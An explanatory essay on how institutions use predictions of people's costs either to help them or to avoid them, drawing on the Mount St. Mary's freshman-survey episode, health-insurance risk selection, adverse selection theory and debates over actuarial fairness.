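# Prediction models that let institutions avoid costly people rather than help them

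## How one prediction can serve help or avoidance

Institutions use statistical models to predict which people will cost them money. A health insurer predicts medical spending, a lender predicts default, and a college predicts which students will drop out. An institution can use such a prediction to find people who need help and reach them early, or to keep them out. Economists have studied this choice mostly in health insurance, where they call sorting people by expected cost "risk selection". The same choice arises when an institution gives an AI system a goal, such as lower costs, without specifying how to reach it.

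Here, a scored person is someone about whom a model makes a prediction that an institution acts on. The deployer is the institution that runs the model and sets its objective. Avoidance is any act that keeps out, drives away or drops people an institution expects to lose money on.

### The freshman survey at Mount St. Mary's

Mount St. Mary's University is a small Catholic university in Emmitsburg, Maryland. On August 22, 2015, during orientation, its new freshmen filled out a survey that the president's office had developed. The introduction said there were "no wrong answers" and promised students insights into their responses and advice on courses and activities, according to the copy in How Did We Get Into This Mess' *Resource* (2016), a post on a personal blog. The questions covered depression and family finances, as a former philosophy professor at the university told Scott (2016), in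 *Mount St. Mary's president resigns in the wake of "bunnies" comment*.

The evening before, the president, Simon Newman, had emailed the provost his plan: "My short term goal is to have 20-25 people leave by the 25th." He expected this to raise retention by "4-5%". The student newspaper, The Mountain Echo, published the emails in January 2016 in *Mount President's Attempt to Improve Retention Rate Included Seeking Dismissal*. The university counted its freshmen for the federal government on September 25. The retention rate is the share of those freshmen who come back for a second year, so a student who leaves before the count is not included in the calculation.

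Newman's figure is about right. The class had roughly 500 students, going by the Associated Press' *Fewer commit to college after firestorm over its president* (2016), and Inside Higher Ed gave the share of Mount freshmen who return as 78 percent, or 390 of the 500. If 20 to 25 students who would have dropped out anyway leave before the count, those 390 are out of 475 to 480, and the rate rises to 81 or 82 percent. This is a gain of three or four percentage points, or 4 to 5 percent of the old rate, but no additional students stay in college. The gain depends entirely on predicting who would drop out. If the university had picked 25 students at random, most of them would otherwise have returned, and the rate would have stayed about the same.

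The plan failed. The associate provost had already told Newman that the university could dismiss students only for missing classes or causing a disturbance. Greg Murry, who ran the freshman symposium, objected that the university didn't have the information to know who would fail and might remove students who would have succeeded. According to Murry, Newman answered that there would be "some collateral damage". The president's office had the reporting deadline moved to October 2 to allow more time to collect names, but nobody supplied any.

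The chairman of the trustees, John Coyne, gave a different account of the program. In Mount St. Mary's University's *Message from the Chairman of the Board of Trustees*, he wrote that it was meant to retain students by identifying and helping those at risk within their first six weeks. A conversation about leaving, with a tuition refund, would follow only if necessary. Newman also said he wanted to help, though for some students that might mean helping them see that a cheaper public college would suit them better. He resigned on February 29, 2016, after weeks of publicity about a remark comparing struggling freshmen to bunnies that one has to drown.

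The two accounts are closer than they look, because a student who is going to fail does gain from leaving in September with a refund instead of in May with a debt. But in his email, Newman set a target number of departures and a deadline. He took the deadline from the federal count, which has no bearing on when a student is better off leaving. So the email is stronger evidence of the purpose than the trustees' later description, especially since Coyne complained that the emails were quoted selectively but did not dispute that they were real.

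Many colleges use predictions of this kind to help students. *Selling Student Success*, a study of the companies that sell such tools, mentions a 2018 survey in which 89 percent of respondents in higher education reported using predictive analytics for some purpose. In the usual arrangement, as described in The EDU Ledger's *The algorithm in the advising office*, software combines attendance, course and financial aid records into a score for each student and alerts an adviser when the score crosses a threshold. Even here, the interests of the student and the college overlap only partly. *Selling Student Success* found that the vendors talk about equity but stress their products' financial value to the institution.

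The harm from a wrong prediction also depends on how the institution uses the score. Gándara and Anahideh (2025), in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, report that among students who go on to graduate, such models wrongly predict failure more often for those who are Black or Hispanic. A wrongly flagged student may end up in an unnecessary meeting or the wrong course if the score prompts a call from an adviser, but may lose a degree if it prompts an invitation to leave. Grace Wagler, a junior at Mount St. Mary's, told Scott that she had struggled badly as a freshman and would have left if someone had told her she was a poor fit.

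### When avoidance pays

An institution gains by avoiding anyone it expects to cost more than they bring in. At Mount St. Mary's, a student's value to the institution depended partly on their effect on a published rate. The reasoning is easier to follow in health insurance, where the value is money and many insurers work under capitation, a fixed payment per member for a period, regardless of how much care the member uses.

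Suppose a health plan receives $10,000 a year for each of 1,000 members. Of these, 900 cost $6,000 each and 100 cost $46,000 each. The plan takes in and spends $10 million, so it breaks even. Suppose also that it can predict who the 100 are.

The plan could offer its costly members a program of closer care that costs $3,000 per person and cuts medical costs by 10 percent, or $4,600. The plan would then save a net $1,600 on each member, who would presumably be healthier. Or the plan could lose the member, giving up $10,000 in revenue and avoiding $46,000 in costs, for a gain of $36,000. This gain only shifts the costs, because the member still needs the care and another insurer, the state or the member now pays for it.

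| The plan's yearly result on one costly member | Plan receives $10,000 | Plan receives $46,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −$36,000 | $0 |
| Runs the care program | −$34,400 | +$1,600 |
| Loses the member | $0 | $0 |

Under the flat payment, the plan gains more than twenty times as much by losing the member as by helping. The care program would have to cut the member's costs by about 85 percent for the two gains to be equal. With a payment of $46,000, the plan gains nothing by avoiding the member and still gains $1,600 by helping. This need not cost the payer more, since $46,000 for each costly member and $6,000 for each of the others again adds up to $10 million. Adjusting payments to members' predicted costs is called risk adjustment. Medicare, the US public insurance program for older and disabled people, does this for the private plans it pays, as MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage program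 payment system* (2024) explains. The payment has to be based on predicted costs rather than actual bills. If the payer reimbursed whatever the plan spent on medical care, the payer would get the $4,600 saving and the plan would lose the $3,000 it spent on the care program.

Let *c* be a person's expected cost, *p* the payment, and *k* the institution's cost of avoiding them, including legal risk and damage to its reputation. Avoidance is profitable when *c* − *p* > *k*. If a program of help costs *h* and saves *s*, avoidance is more profitable than help when *c* − *p* − *k* > *s* − *h*. In the example, avoidance is more profitable unless it costs the plan more than $34,400 per member. Because avoidance has a cost, *Ignoring small predictable profits and losses* (van Barneveld, Lamers and colleagues, 2000) proposed leaving small expected losses out when measuring the incentive. An insurer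 is unlikely to spend money and risk a scandal to be rid of a member who loses it $50.

An insurer can avoid people on whom it predicts a loss only if it also has some action available that could sort people, and if costly and low-cost people respond to that action differently, according to *Selection Incentives for Health Insurers in the Presence of Sophisticated Risk Adjustment* (Van Kleef, Eijkenaar and van Vliet, 2019). The two groups usually do respond differently. In the Netherlands in 2009, people aged 25 to 44 switched insurers ten times as often as people aged 75 and over, so an offer aimed at people willing to switch already reaches a younger and healthier group.

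### Why a fixed price matters

A high predicted cost does not by itself make a person unprofitable. An insurer that can set its own prices can charge $46,000 to a person it expects to cost $46,000, so it has no reason to turn away a customer who can pay. Setting prices this way is part of ordinary underwriting, which means deciding whether to insure or lend to someone, and on what terms. Van de Ven and Schut (2007), in *Risk Equalization In An Individual Health Insurance Market*, put the possible range of prices in a free market at €400 to €40,000 per person per year.

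Most societies do not accept charging sick people more for health insurance, so governments restrict the price. Under community rating, an insurer must charge everyone in an area the same premium, or nearly the same. The healthy then pay part of the cost of the sick, which is the purpose of the rule. But the insurer also knows it will lose money on every sick member, so it can use the predictions it would have used to set prices to identify whom to avoid.

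The prediction need not be a clever one. In 1993 and 1994 the Dutch government calculated payments to its public insurers from age and sex alone. Van de Ven, van Vliet and colleagues, in *Risk-Adjusted Capitation*, found that the tenth of the population with the highest spending in one year went on to spend about double the average for their age and sex for at least four more years. An insurer could find these people in its own claims records. (It had little reason to act on this at the time, because the government reimbursed 97.5 percent of the difference between actual and predicted spending.)

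Under a fixed price, an insurer can also lose money by providing good service. Van Kleef and colleagues describe a Dutch insurer that offered a supplementary plan attractive to women who expected to give birth that year. Many joined, and because the payment formula did not compensate for the cost of pregnancy, the insurer lost heavily and withdrew the plan. Other insurers learned from its loss. Van Kleef and colleagues call the story anecdotal, but the outcome follows directly from the condition above.

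Customers also make predictions, and those who know they are costly tend to buy more cover or credit. This tendency, called adverse selection, raises the price for everyone in the pool. Another of its harms, according to *Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* (Cutler and Zeckhauser, 1998), is that insurers distort their policies to get a better mix of members. This is one form of cream-skimming, or attracting and keeping people who cost less than the payment they bring and leaving the rest to others. In the example, each healthy member brings the plan $4,000 more than they cost, so the plan would have to attract nine of them to gain as much as it gains by losing one costly member. Van de Ven and Schut report that the economist Victor Fuchs called shedding costly members "lemon dropping" and argued that, for this reason, it can be more effective than attracting healthy ones.

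### The means of avoidance

Institutions have many ways to avoid people. They appear here roughly in order of how easy their purpose is to recognize, starting with the easiest. Most of the examples come from van de Ven and Schut.

- Refusal. The insurer or lender turns the applicant down. Many health systems forbid this.
- Price. A quote that nobody could pay works as a refusal. Van de Ven and Schut suspect that insurers prefer to reject very sick applicants outright, because a premium of €60,000 would cause more outrage.
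- Benefit design. A plan leaves certain drugs off its list, sets a high deductible, or does not contract with the doctors who have the best reputation for treating an expensive disease. Economists call this service-level selection: the plan becomes unattractive to costly people without refusing anyone.
- Targeted advertising. The insurer directs its mailings at healthy people, or rewards brokers for sending unhealthy people elsewhere. People who never receive the offer do not know that they missed it.
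- Poor service. Reimbursements come late and letters go unanswered. A doctor who shares the financial risk can keep the mother of an asthmatic child waiting, or suggest a colleague who is "more specialized".
- Non-renewal. The insurer ends a contract or withdraws a whole plan. The members certainly notice, but they can rarely tell whether their predicted cost was the reason. An insurer may also pay a sick member to go, and the tuition refund at Mount St. Mary's resembles such a payment.

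Insurers have recently used sales channels in this way. In October 2025, the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Unfair Trade practices in marketing insurance products to Idahoans eligible for Medicare* warned carriers that had removed applications from their websites, urged agents not to sell their plans, or changed or stopped commissions. STAT News' *Major health insurers like Humana, UnitedHealth are cutting broker commissions* (2025) described the same practices at several large companies. Idaho tried to stop them, but a federal judge barred the state from acting against two insurers (Becker's, *Federal judge blocks Idaho from enforcing Medicare Advantage commission rules*). The practice has continued. Aetna confirmed to Becker's that it would stop paying commissions on certain plans from September 15, 2026, and called this a business decision after a routine review (*Aetna to cut Medicare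 Advantage broker commissions*). These steps are good evidence that insurers try to shrink plans that lose money, but weak evidence that they use predictions about individuals to do it, because the steps make a plan harder to join for healthy and sick people alike.

### What would count as evidence

Comparing payments with expected costs can show that an institution has an incentive to avoid costly people. Whether the people it enrolls actually cost less than the payments assume is a separate question. Even if they do, showing that the institution used a prediction to bring this about takes different evidence, because healthy people may join a plan for their own reasons.

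Medicare Advantage, the private and mostly capitated health plans that US Medicare beneficiaries may choose instead of traditional Medicare, shows that evidence for one of these claims may not establish the others. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, finds favorable selection there: members would cost less than predicted by their risk scores (each person's predicted cost relative to the average). The commission adds that the available data are often insufficient to separate the causes. At Mount St. Mary's, by contrast, the emails document the incentive and the intention, but no change in enrollment followed.

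### Five views and where they part

Some economists and insurers defend selecting and pricing customers by predicted risk. They think it fair that people pay for the risk they bring, and they warn that a seller who ignores risk will end up with only costly customers. The size of that danger depends on how many low-risk people actually leave when everyone pays the same price. Critics reply that avoiding costly people moves costs around without reducing them, uses up money on sorting, and withdraws protection from people just when they turn out to need it. Their case depends on how much institutions spend on sorting and how much protection is lost.

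Others would keep the predictions and change their consequences. One proposal is to pay institutions more for costly people, as in the right-hand column of the table. This works if the payment formula comes close to each person's expected cost and institutions cannot inflate the scores. Another proposal is to predict need, or how much a person would benefit from help, instead of cost. The example assumed that the care program works equally well for all 100 costly members, but in practice the most expensive people may not be the ones who would benefit most. Still others would ban certain data and certain refusals outright, but deployers can infer the forbidden facts from permitted data or avoid people in less visible ways.

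Two factual questions matter to all of these positions. One is whether health plans act on predictions about who will cost them money. The other is whether more accurate predictions bring more borrowers into the credit market or shut more out.

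## The case for choosing and pricing people by predicted risk

The economic argument for sorting people by risk starts from what can happen when sellers do not. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, asked why people over 65 had great difficulty buying medical insurance when insurers could have charged them more. He answered that applicants know more about their own health than the insurer does. When the price rises, the healthiest buyers drop out. Those who stay are sicker on average, so the price has to rise again. This cycle, which economists call unraveling or a death spiral, can continue until nobody buys at any price.

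Suppose Ann expects medical bills of $100 this year, Ben $200 and Carla $600. All three dislike uncertainty, so each would pay up to 25 percent more than their expected bills for full cover: $125, $250 and $750. An insurer that has no running costs and cannot tell them apart charges the average, $300. Ann and Ben decline because that is more than they would pay. With only Carla left, the insurer raises the price to $600, and she still buys. An insurer that can predict each person's bills charges $100, $200 and $600, and all three buy.

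| Gain from insurance (the most each would pay, minus the price) | Shared price, free to leave | Priced by risk | Shared price, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $0 (uninsured) | $25 | −$175 |
| Ben | $0 (uninsured) | $50 | −$50 |
| Carla | $150 | $150 | $450 |
| Total | $150 | $225 | $225 |

Carla pays $600 whether the shared price collapses or the insurer prices by risk, so pricing by risk helps Ann and Ben without costing her more than the collapse would. Under a compulsory shared price, she would pay $300 less than under pricing by risk, and the total gain would be the same. The example is therefore an argument against a shared price that people can refuse, but not against compulsory insurance. Akerlof used his theory to argue for Medicare.

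### When insurers also choose how much cover to sell

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, showed that hidden risk can do damage even if everyone stays in the market. In their model, insurers choose the amount of cover as well as the price. If high-risk and low-risk customers all buy the same policy, a rival can offer slightly less cover at a lower rate. Low-risk customers switch to the rival because they are less likely to need the missing cover. High-risk customers stay, and their insurer now loses money on them, so no shared policy can last.

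The market may never reach a stable state, especially if few customers are high-risk. If it does, high-risk customers buy full cover at a price that matches their risk. Low-risk customers get a lower rate, but only on a policy with too little cover to attract high-risk customers.

Low-risk customers can lose a lot when insurers don't know each person's risk. Suppose people with an income of $10,000 would lose $7,500 in an accident, and their utility is the square root of their income. Half of them have a 50 percent chance of an accident, and the other half have a 10 percent chance. The high-risk half buy full cover for $3,750. The low-risk half pay 10 cents per dollar of cover, but can buy only about $1,040 of it, because high-risk customers would switch to any larger policy at that rate. If insurers knew everyone's risk, the low-risk half could insure the whole $7,500 for $750, and the high-risk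 half would still pay $3,750. This is why Rothschild and Stiglitz wrote that if high-risk people would admit their risk, others would gain and nobody would lose.

An institution that can predict a person's risk well doesn't need the person to disclose it. The economist Michael Spence described this effect in a 2021 talk, *A Reverse Adverse Selection Effect Enabled by Big Data*. He pointed to lenders who use big data to reach people previously outside the credit market. But he doubted that the same would be desirable in health insurance, where people might be able to insure against everything except the illnesses they are likely to get.

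### How often shared prices unravel

A person stays in the pool as long as (1 + *r*)*L* ≥ *P*, where *L* is their expected loss, *r* is the extra fraction they would pay for certainty, and *P* is the shared price. Ann would stay at $300 only if she were willing to pay three times her expected bills. The result changes if people's risks are closer together. In *Premium Justice*, Pantin (2025) gives the example of Charles, who expects medical costs of $5,000, and David, who expects $3,500. Each would also pay 25 percent extra. The shared price is $4,250 and David would pay up to $4,375, so both men stay.

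Pantin, a legal scholar, defends pricing by risk but thinks unraveling is a poor reason for it, because rough categories are usually enough to keep low-risk people in the pool. Many people also renew out of habit or misjudge their own risk, and death spirals are surprisingly hard to find in practice. Donahue and Barocas (2021), in *Better Together?*, likewise note that adverse selection has been less of a threat than theory suggests. If so, unraveling is a reason for some sorting, but not for making the categories ever finer. In newer theoretical work, Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko also found that a shared policy survives when insurers and customers in the 1976 model can choose what information to disclose, with high-risk customers buying extra cover at their own rate.

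Even Akerlof's evidence is ambiguous. He cited a 1956 survey in which 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31 percent of those over 65. Among men over 65, however, average medical expenses were $70 for the insured and $80 for the uninsured. If mainly the sickest had been buying insurance, the insured should have had higher expenses. These are raw averages from one survey, but they fit better with insurers turning sick people away. Akerlof himself wrote that insurers "do their own 'adverse selection'", since most cover came through employers and people generally had to be healthy to have a job.

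The actuary Guy Thomas argues in *Why insurance works better with some adverse selection* that some low-risk people can leave a shared pool without making insurance as a whole work less well. He judges a market by the share of losses it covers instead of the number of people it insures. Suppose 900 people each expect to lose $100 and 100 people each expect to lose $400. If insurers price by risk and half of each group buys, insurance covers 500 people and $65,000 of expected losses. If insurers instead charge everyone $160, and 360 low-risk and 90 high-risk people buy, insurance covers only 450 people but $72,000 of expected losses. Whether real markets behave this way depends on how strongly each group responds to price. In the example of Ann, Ben and Carla, pricing by risk does better on Thomas's measure as well.

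### Actuarial fairness, prevention and solvency

Many defenders of pricing by risk consider it fair as well as efficient. A premium is actuarially fair if it equals the expected loss of the person who pays it, leaving aside the insurer's running costs. Cautious people then do not subsidize careless ones. In October 2025 Sean Kevelighan argued that without such pricing "lower-risk consumers would end up subsidizing riskier ones". He is chief executive of Triple-I, a US industry body whose members write almost half of the country's property and casualty premiums. Saraste, who chairs the insurance committee of the Actuarial Association of Europe, was more cautious in *Health data, actuarial fairness and the hidden risk of discrimination* (March 2026). Saraste wrote that insurers must rely on accurate data to price risks appropriately, but also that preventing discrimination is becoming more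 complex.

Prices that follow risk can also reward prevention. If insurance costs more at the edge of a fire-prone forest, fewer people will build there, and those who do have a reason to protect their homes. Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz (2014), in *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws*, list this among the reasons for letting insurers discriminate. It applies only when people can change the risk and know what affects the price. With predictive models they often don't know, and some models reward changes that don't reduce the risk. Under the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification*, a draft standard approved for comment in 2023 and still being revised in 2025 (*2025 Annual Report*), US actuaries would need a rational explanation of why a characteristic goes with higher cost, but not proof that it causes the cost. Triple-I reports that the tenth of drivers with the lowest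 insurance scores, which draw on credit records, have twice as many collision claims as the tenth with the highest. That is a good reason to think the score predicts claims, but a driver who improves it by paying off a debt gets cheaper insurance without driving any better.

Another argument for pricing by risk is that it keeps insurers solvent. The Actuarial Standards Board points to the assessment societies, which sold life insurance at rates that ignored age, and failed. Triple-I warns that overcharging some customers and undercharging others puts an insurer's ability to pay claims at risk. But an insurer stays solvent as long as its premiums together cover its claims. Three payments of $300 cover Ann, Ben and Carla's bills just as well as payments of $100, $200 and $600. A shared price threatens solvency if Ann and Ben can leave, or if the insurer misjudges who will join, so the solvency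 argument is mostly the unraveling argument restated. Triple-I also complains of regulators who hold premiums down while repair costs rise. That can bankrupt an insurer, but the cause is that premiums are too low overall, and it would happen even if every customer paid the same.

### Risks nobody chose

Actuarial fairness, as Donahue and Barocas point out, does not depend on whether people are responsible for their risk. A person with an inherited disease pays more, just as a reckless driver does, although the phrase about the cautious and the careless suggests that high-risk people are to blame. A defender could limit the principle to risks that people choose, but Avraham and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate those risks from the rest in health. Much behavior that looks voluntary comes from addiction or from habits formed in childhood, and it is closely correlated with poverty.

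The philosopher Norman Daniels made the best-known attack on the principle during the AIDS epidemic. Two defenders of the insurers, Clifford and Iuculano, had written in 1987 that an insurer has a "responsibility" to set each premium according to the policyholder's risk, and that banning HIV tests would therefore be unfair to everyone else. Daniels (1990), in *Insurability and the HIV Epidemic*, replied that they had confused an accurate price with a just one. To get from one to the other, he argued, they needed a further argument:

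1. A person's individual differences, including good health, are among their personal assets.
2. People are entitled to gain from any of their personal assets.
3. Social arrangements are just only if they respect this entitlement.
4. So healthy people are entitled to an insurance market in which their health earns them a lower price.

Daniels rejected the second step. He wrote that race and sex can also bring an advantage in the market, yet Americans believe that employers should ignore them in hiring and pay. So at least some differences should not give people an advantage, and anyone who thinks that health should give them one has to explain why.

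One could reply that society treats insurance differently from employment. Avraham and colleagues surveyed US state laws and found that bans on insurers using even the most suspect traits were quite rare. But what lawmakers have tolerated doesn't settle Daniels's question of what is just. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, whose view Pantin reports, makes a different objection, that a classification is wrong if it demeans people, however accurate it is. On this view, charging Black customers a higher premium would be wrong even if the claims data supported it. The objection is strong against pricing by race but has little force against charging more for a house on a flood plain.

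Defenders can also give up the idea that each person should cover their own costs. Pantin does, because hardly any other market works that way. A buffet, for example, charges large and small eaters the same. Heath (2007), in *Reasonable Restrictions on Underwriting*, similarly objects that the two main defenses of sorting by risk would give insurers far more freedom than most other businesses have. But he also rejects the three main arguments that actuarially fair premiums are unjust. He defends a limited right to underwrite, which society may override when other important goods are at stake.

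### Dividing the gains from insurance

Pantin's own defense starts from equality in what people gain from being insured, not in what they pay. At the shared price of $4,250, Charles gains $2,000 and David only $125. If each pays his own expected cost, Charles gains $1,250 and David $875. Pantin argues that because the pool requires both of them, neither has a better claim to the gain, and pricing by risk divides it more equally.

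This is probably the best moral argument for the view, because it does not assume that anyone deserves their good health. But Pantin does not carry it through to a fully equal division, which would give each man a gain of $1,062.50 and charge Charles, the sicker man, $5,187.50, more than he is expected to cost. Few people would call that fair to him, which suggests that the risk-based price seemed fair for some reason other than equal gains. The measure of gain also depends on what people are willing to pay, and so partly on what they can afford, but Pantin assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone.

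In *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness*, Heras, Pradier and Teira (2024) call a price fair if the insurer and the customer agree on it while equally uncertain about the insured event. This definition supports ordinary insurance contracts, but it is hard to reconcile with predictive models, because an insurer with a detailed forecast that the customer has never seen is less uncertain than the customer.

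### Leaving redistribution to taxes

If Carla has only $400 to spend, she cannot pay her price of $600 and goes uninsured. Pricing by risk gets all three people insured only if they can all pay, and many people could not pay the free-market premiums that van de Ven and Schut estimated for the sickest.

The usual reply is that governments should help people like Carla through taxes and subsidies and leave prices alone. Kenneth Arrow gave the economic basis for this in *Uncertainty and Medical Care* (1963), where he explained that, under certain conditions, one can judge how a society distributes wealth separately from how its markets allocate goods. In the example, the government could tax Ann $200 and Ben $100 and give Carla $300. Each would then pay $300 in total, as they would under a compulsory shared price, and insurers would have no reason to avoid Carla. Pantin adds that private insurance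 depends on voluntary exchange, and only the government can force transfers that people would not agree to.

There are three difficulties with this. First, Arrow's conditions include good information, and Stiglitz notes in *The Revolution of Information Economics* that the result generally fails without it. Second, the government has to know that Carla's expected cost is $600, so it needs a prediction as good as the insurer's. Pantin reports Logue and Avraham's argument that a ban on using certain genetic information could sometimes transfer the money more cheaply, because a shared price moves roughly the right amount without an official calculating it. Third, a subsidy helps Carla only if the government pays it. Pantin concedes that if insurance regulation is the only politically possible way to meet basic needs, the argument against pricing by risk is strong.

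### Refusing people instead of charging them more

These arguments all support charging Carla $600, but none shows that an insurer may refuse her when she is willing to pay it. A person who is refused gets no benefit from insurance and no price that could reward prevention. Yet insurers do refuse people. Daniels cites a 1988 survey by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, which found that nearly all insurers denied cover to people with AIDS. Among commercial insurers, 86 percent screened applicants for HIV, and some insurers tried to guess applicants' sexual orientation from their occupation and marital status.

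Refusing customers can make sense when an insurer knows too little about their risk. Akerlof's insurers had no price at which they could safely sell to people over 65, because they could not tell the healthy from the sick. Better prediction would let an insurer offer individual prices to a group it used to turn away as a whole. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Potential Bias in Marketing and Underwriting Practices in Property and Casualty Insurance* (2026) gives sample rules for a fictitious insurer, which accepts no drivers over 75 and no log homes. The insurer would have less need for rules like the age limit if it could estimate the risk of a particular 80-year-old driver.

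Defenders blame other refusals on rules that restrict prices, and the American Academy of Actuaries gives them some support. It warns that if regulators ban certain rating variables, companies may change their marketing or underwriting to avoid customers they expect to price less accurately, which could make insurance harder to get for the people the ban was meant to protect. The Academy offers this as a possibility and does not measure how often it happens. If it is right, a rule that sets Carla's price at $300 may leave her no better off than a $600 price she cannot pay, because insurers may avoid selling to her.

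## The case that avoiding costly people wastes money and weakens insurance

Ann, Ben and Carla each knew their expected medical bills before they bought insurance, so an insurer that predicted those bills learned only what its customers already knew. Many people don't know whether they will be costly. If insurers find out first and act on it, these people face the new risk of being classed as a bad risk, and they can no longer insure against it.

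### Private profit without social value

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) that information can make its holder rich and still be worthless to the community. In his example, everyone owns claims to 200 units of next year's corn if the harvest is good and 80 if it is bad. People can trade these claims but cannot change the harvest. Someone who secretly learns that the harvest will be good can sell the claims that pay out only after a bad harvest, buy more of those that pay out after a good one, and end up with 333 units instead of 200. The extra 133 units come from other people. If everyone hears the news at once, nobody will buy the bad-harvest claims, and everyone consumes 200 units, as they would have without the news.

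Hirshleifer also considered people who own different claims. If the news comes out before they can trade, it makes some of them richer and others poorer by luck. To avoid that gamble, cautious people would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. Economists call this loss from early information the Hirshleifer effect.

The same thing happens in insurance. Suppose a person has $20,000 and is equally likely to face an expected loss of $1,000 or $9,000. Their utility is the logarithm of their wealth, so an extra dollar matters less to them the more they have. If nobody can tell which loss to expect, an insurer with no running costs charges $5,000 for full cover, and the person keeps $15,000 for certain. If insurers predict the loss first and set premiums to match, the person keeps either $19,000 or $11,000. That gamble is worth the same to them as a certain $14,457 or so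 (the square root of 19,000 × 11,000). Prediction therefore leaves each person worse off by the equivalent of about $543 without preventing any losses, and the data and the model cost extra.

An insurer would still want the prediction. If it alone could tell the two groups apart, it could offer low-risk people cover for $4,000 and earn $3,000 on each, while its rivals were left with people who cost $9,000 and pay $5,000.

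The $543 is a loss to people who don't yet know their risk. Someone who already knows they are low-risk gains $4,000 from accurate premiums. A person who buys cover before anyone makes the prediction is protected for as long as the policy lasts. The $543 also assumes that high-risk people can still buy insurance for $9,000. If insurers refuse them, those people are worse off than with a certain $11,000, because they also face uncertainty about the size of their loss.

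### The contest between rival insurers

When insurers cannot vary the price, they can use predictions to pass costly people to one another. Take two health plans like the one in the earlier example, which receives $10,000 for each member and loses $36,000 on each costly one. Suppose either plan can move 20 costly members to the other by spending $500,000 a year on prediction, targeted advertising and benefit design. Moving them saves one plan $720,000 and costs the other the same amount.

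| Change in one plan's yearly result | Rival spends nothing | Rival spends $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan spends nothing | $0 | −$720,000 |
| Plan spends $500,000 | +$220,000 | −$500,000 |

Each plan is $220,000 better off if it spends the $500,000, whatever its rival does. So both spend it, and each loses 20 costly members but receives 20 from the other. Both end up $500,000 poorer, and the patients need as much care as before. The plans will stop only if moving a costly member costs more than $36,000, or if something reduces the gain from moving one.

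Overconfidence can make the waste worse. Hirshleifer compared such spending to a horse race that costs $100 to run, when knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. If the winning owner would gain $90, no single owner would pay for the race, but several would pay for it together if each was sure of having the fastest horse. Insurers that each trust their own model more than their rivals' are in much the same position. This argument concerns incentives and doesn't measure how much insurers spend on sorting people.

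The history of American health insurance fits the argument fairly well. Until about 1960, the nonprofit Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans dominated the market and charged community rates. *Ad Missions*, an American Prospect essay from the debate over President Clinton's health reform, describes how commercial insurers then drew relatively healthy groups of employees out of the shared pools by offering them cheaper rates. In *Protect the Sick*, the political scientist Deborah Stone (2008) dates the contest for large employers to about 1980, when commercial insurers began to examine each group's past claims. But a 1974 law gave large employers a strong reason to insure their workers themselves, so competition over risk was only one cause of the Blues' decline.

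By the early 1990s, some large insurers wanted to stop competing to avoid sick customers. In November 1991, Prudential ran full-page newspaper advertisements against the practice of refusing small companies that had a few very sick workers. It could take this position because the largest insurers were moving into managed care and no longer relied on sorting small businesses by risk. Many of the roughly 300 companies in the industry's trade association still depended on cream-skimming, and the members could not agree to stop it.

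### Reclassification risk over a lifetime

Health insurance contracts usually last a year, but a person's health can change many times over a working life. Reclassification risk is the risk that a person's premium rises, or that they lose cover, because new information marks them as costly. Banning insurers from pricing by health removes this risk but encourages adverse selection. Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015), in *Equilibria in Health Exchanges*, estimated which of the two does more harm.

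They used medical claims and insurance choices from one large US employer to simulate a market for about 10,000 people aged 25 to 65. Insurers could sell a generous plan that covers 90 percent of costs on average and a basic plan that covers 60 percent, and everyone had to buy one. When insurers had to charge all customers the same price for a plan, everyone bought the basic plan, for $4,051. A person with average caution and a steady income would have paid $619 a year to have everyone in the generous plan instead, priced at its average cost.

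Handel and colleagues then let insurers divide people into four equal groups by predicted cost and set a price for each. The basic plan now cost $289 for the healthiest quarter and $9,802 for the sickest. About a third of the healthiest quarter bought the generous plan, and nobody else did. Even after accounting for the better cover that some people got, a 25-year-old who didn't know how their health would develop would have paid $3,082 a year to go back to a single price. With more groups, more people bought generous cover, but the loss from changing premiums grew faster.

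| Groups with their own price | Share of people in the basic plan | Yearly loss compared with a single price |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | $3,082 |
| 10 | 83% | $5,357 |
| 50 | 63% | $11,578 |
| Every person priced separately | 27% | $14,733 |

The figures in the lower rows are probably too high. The last is more than twice the average person's yearly medical spending of $6,099, and Handel and colleagues warn that their measure of caution can give implausible results when premiums vary this much. The comparison for four groups is more reliable. When they assumed people could save and borrow to get through bad years, the loss from pricing by health fell by about half, to $1,540, but it was still much larger than the loss from adverse selection, which fell to $269.

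Managers were an exception. If they could not borrow, they gained $886 a year from pricing by health, mainly because their premiums were low when they were young and earned much less. This gain disappeared once insurers could also charge by age, as they can in the US exchanges.

The $619 also leaves out people who would drop insurance altogether, because everyone in the main simulation had to buy a plan. The results come from the employees of one company. Handel and colleagues note that Bundorf, Levin and Mahoney had found much smaller losses from reclassification. That earlier work covered only two years and a young, healthy group, limited how high premiums could go, and gave people a cheap plan to fall back on.

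Longer contracts might remove much of the problem without limiting prediction. An insurer could sell a policy that fixes the premium for decades, or compensate customers when their health gets worse. In theory this works if both sides can commit to the contract, but a customer who stays healthy will want to leave for a cheaper policy. Handel and colleagues found almost no empirical research on how much such contracts would help.

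### When the insurer knows more than the customer

Handel and colleagues assume that customers also know the information insurers use to set prices. But an insurer with enough data may understand a customer's risk better than the customer does. *Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) models such a market with a single insurer. The insurer doesn't know each customer's habits, as the customer does, but it knows from population data how habits correlate with a hidden vulnerability to disease. Neither knows whether a particular customer is vulnerable.

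Suppose half of all people have disciplined habits, the other half have indulgent ones, and half of all people are vulnerable. Expected medical bills are as follows:

| | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplined | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Indulgent | $3,000 | $7,000 |

If all the disciplined people are vulnerable and none of the indulgent ones are, a disciplined person should expect bills of $5,000 and an indulgent person $3,000. If vulnerability is unrelated to habits, a disciplined person should expect $3,000 and an indulgent person $5,000. Customers think these two cases are equally likely, and only the insurer knows which is true.

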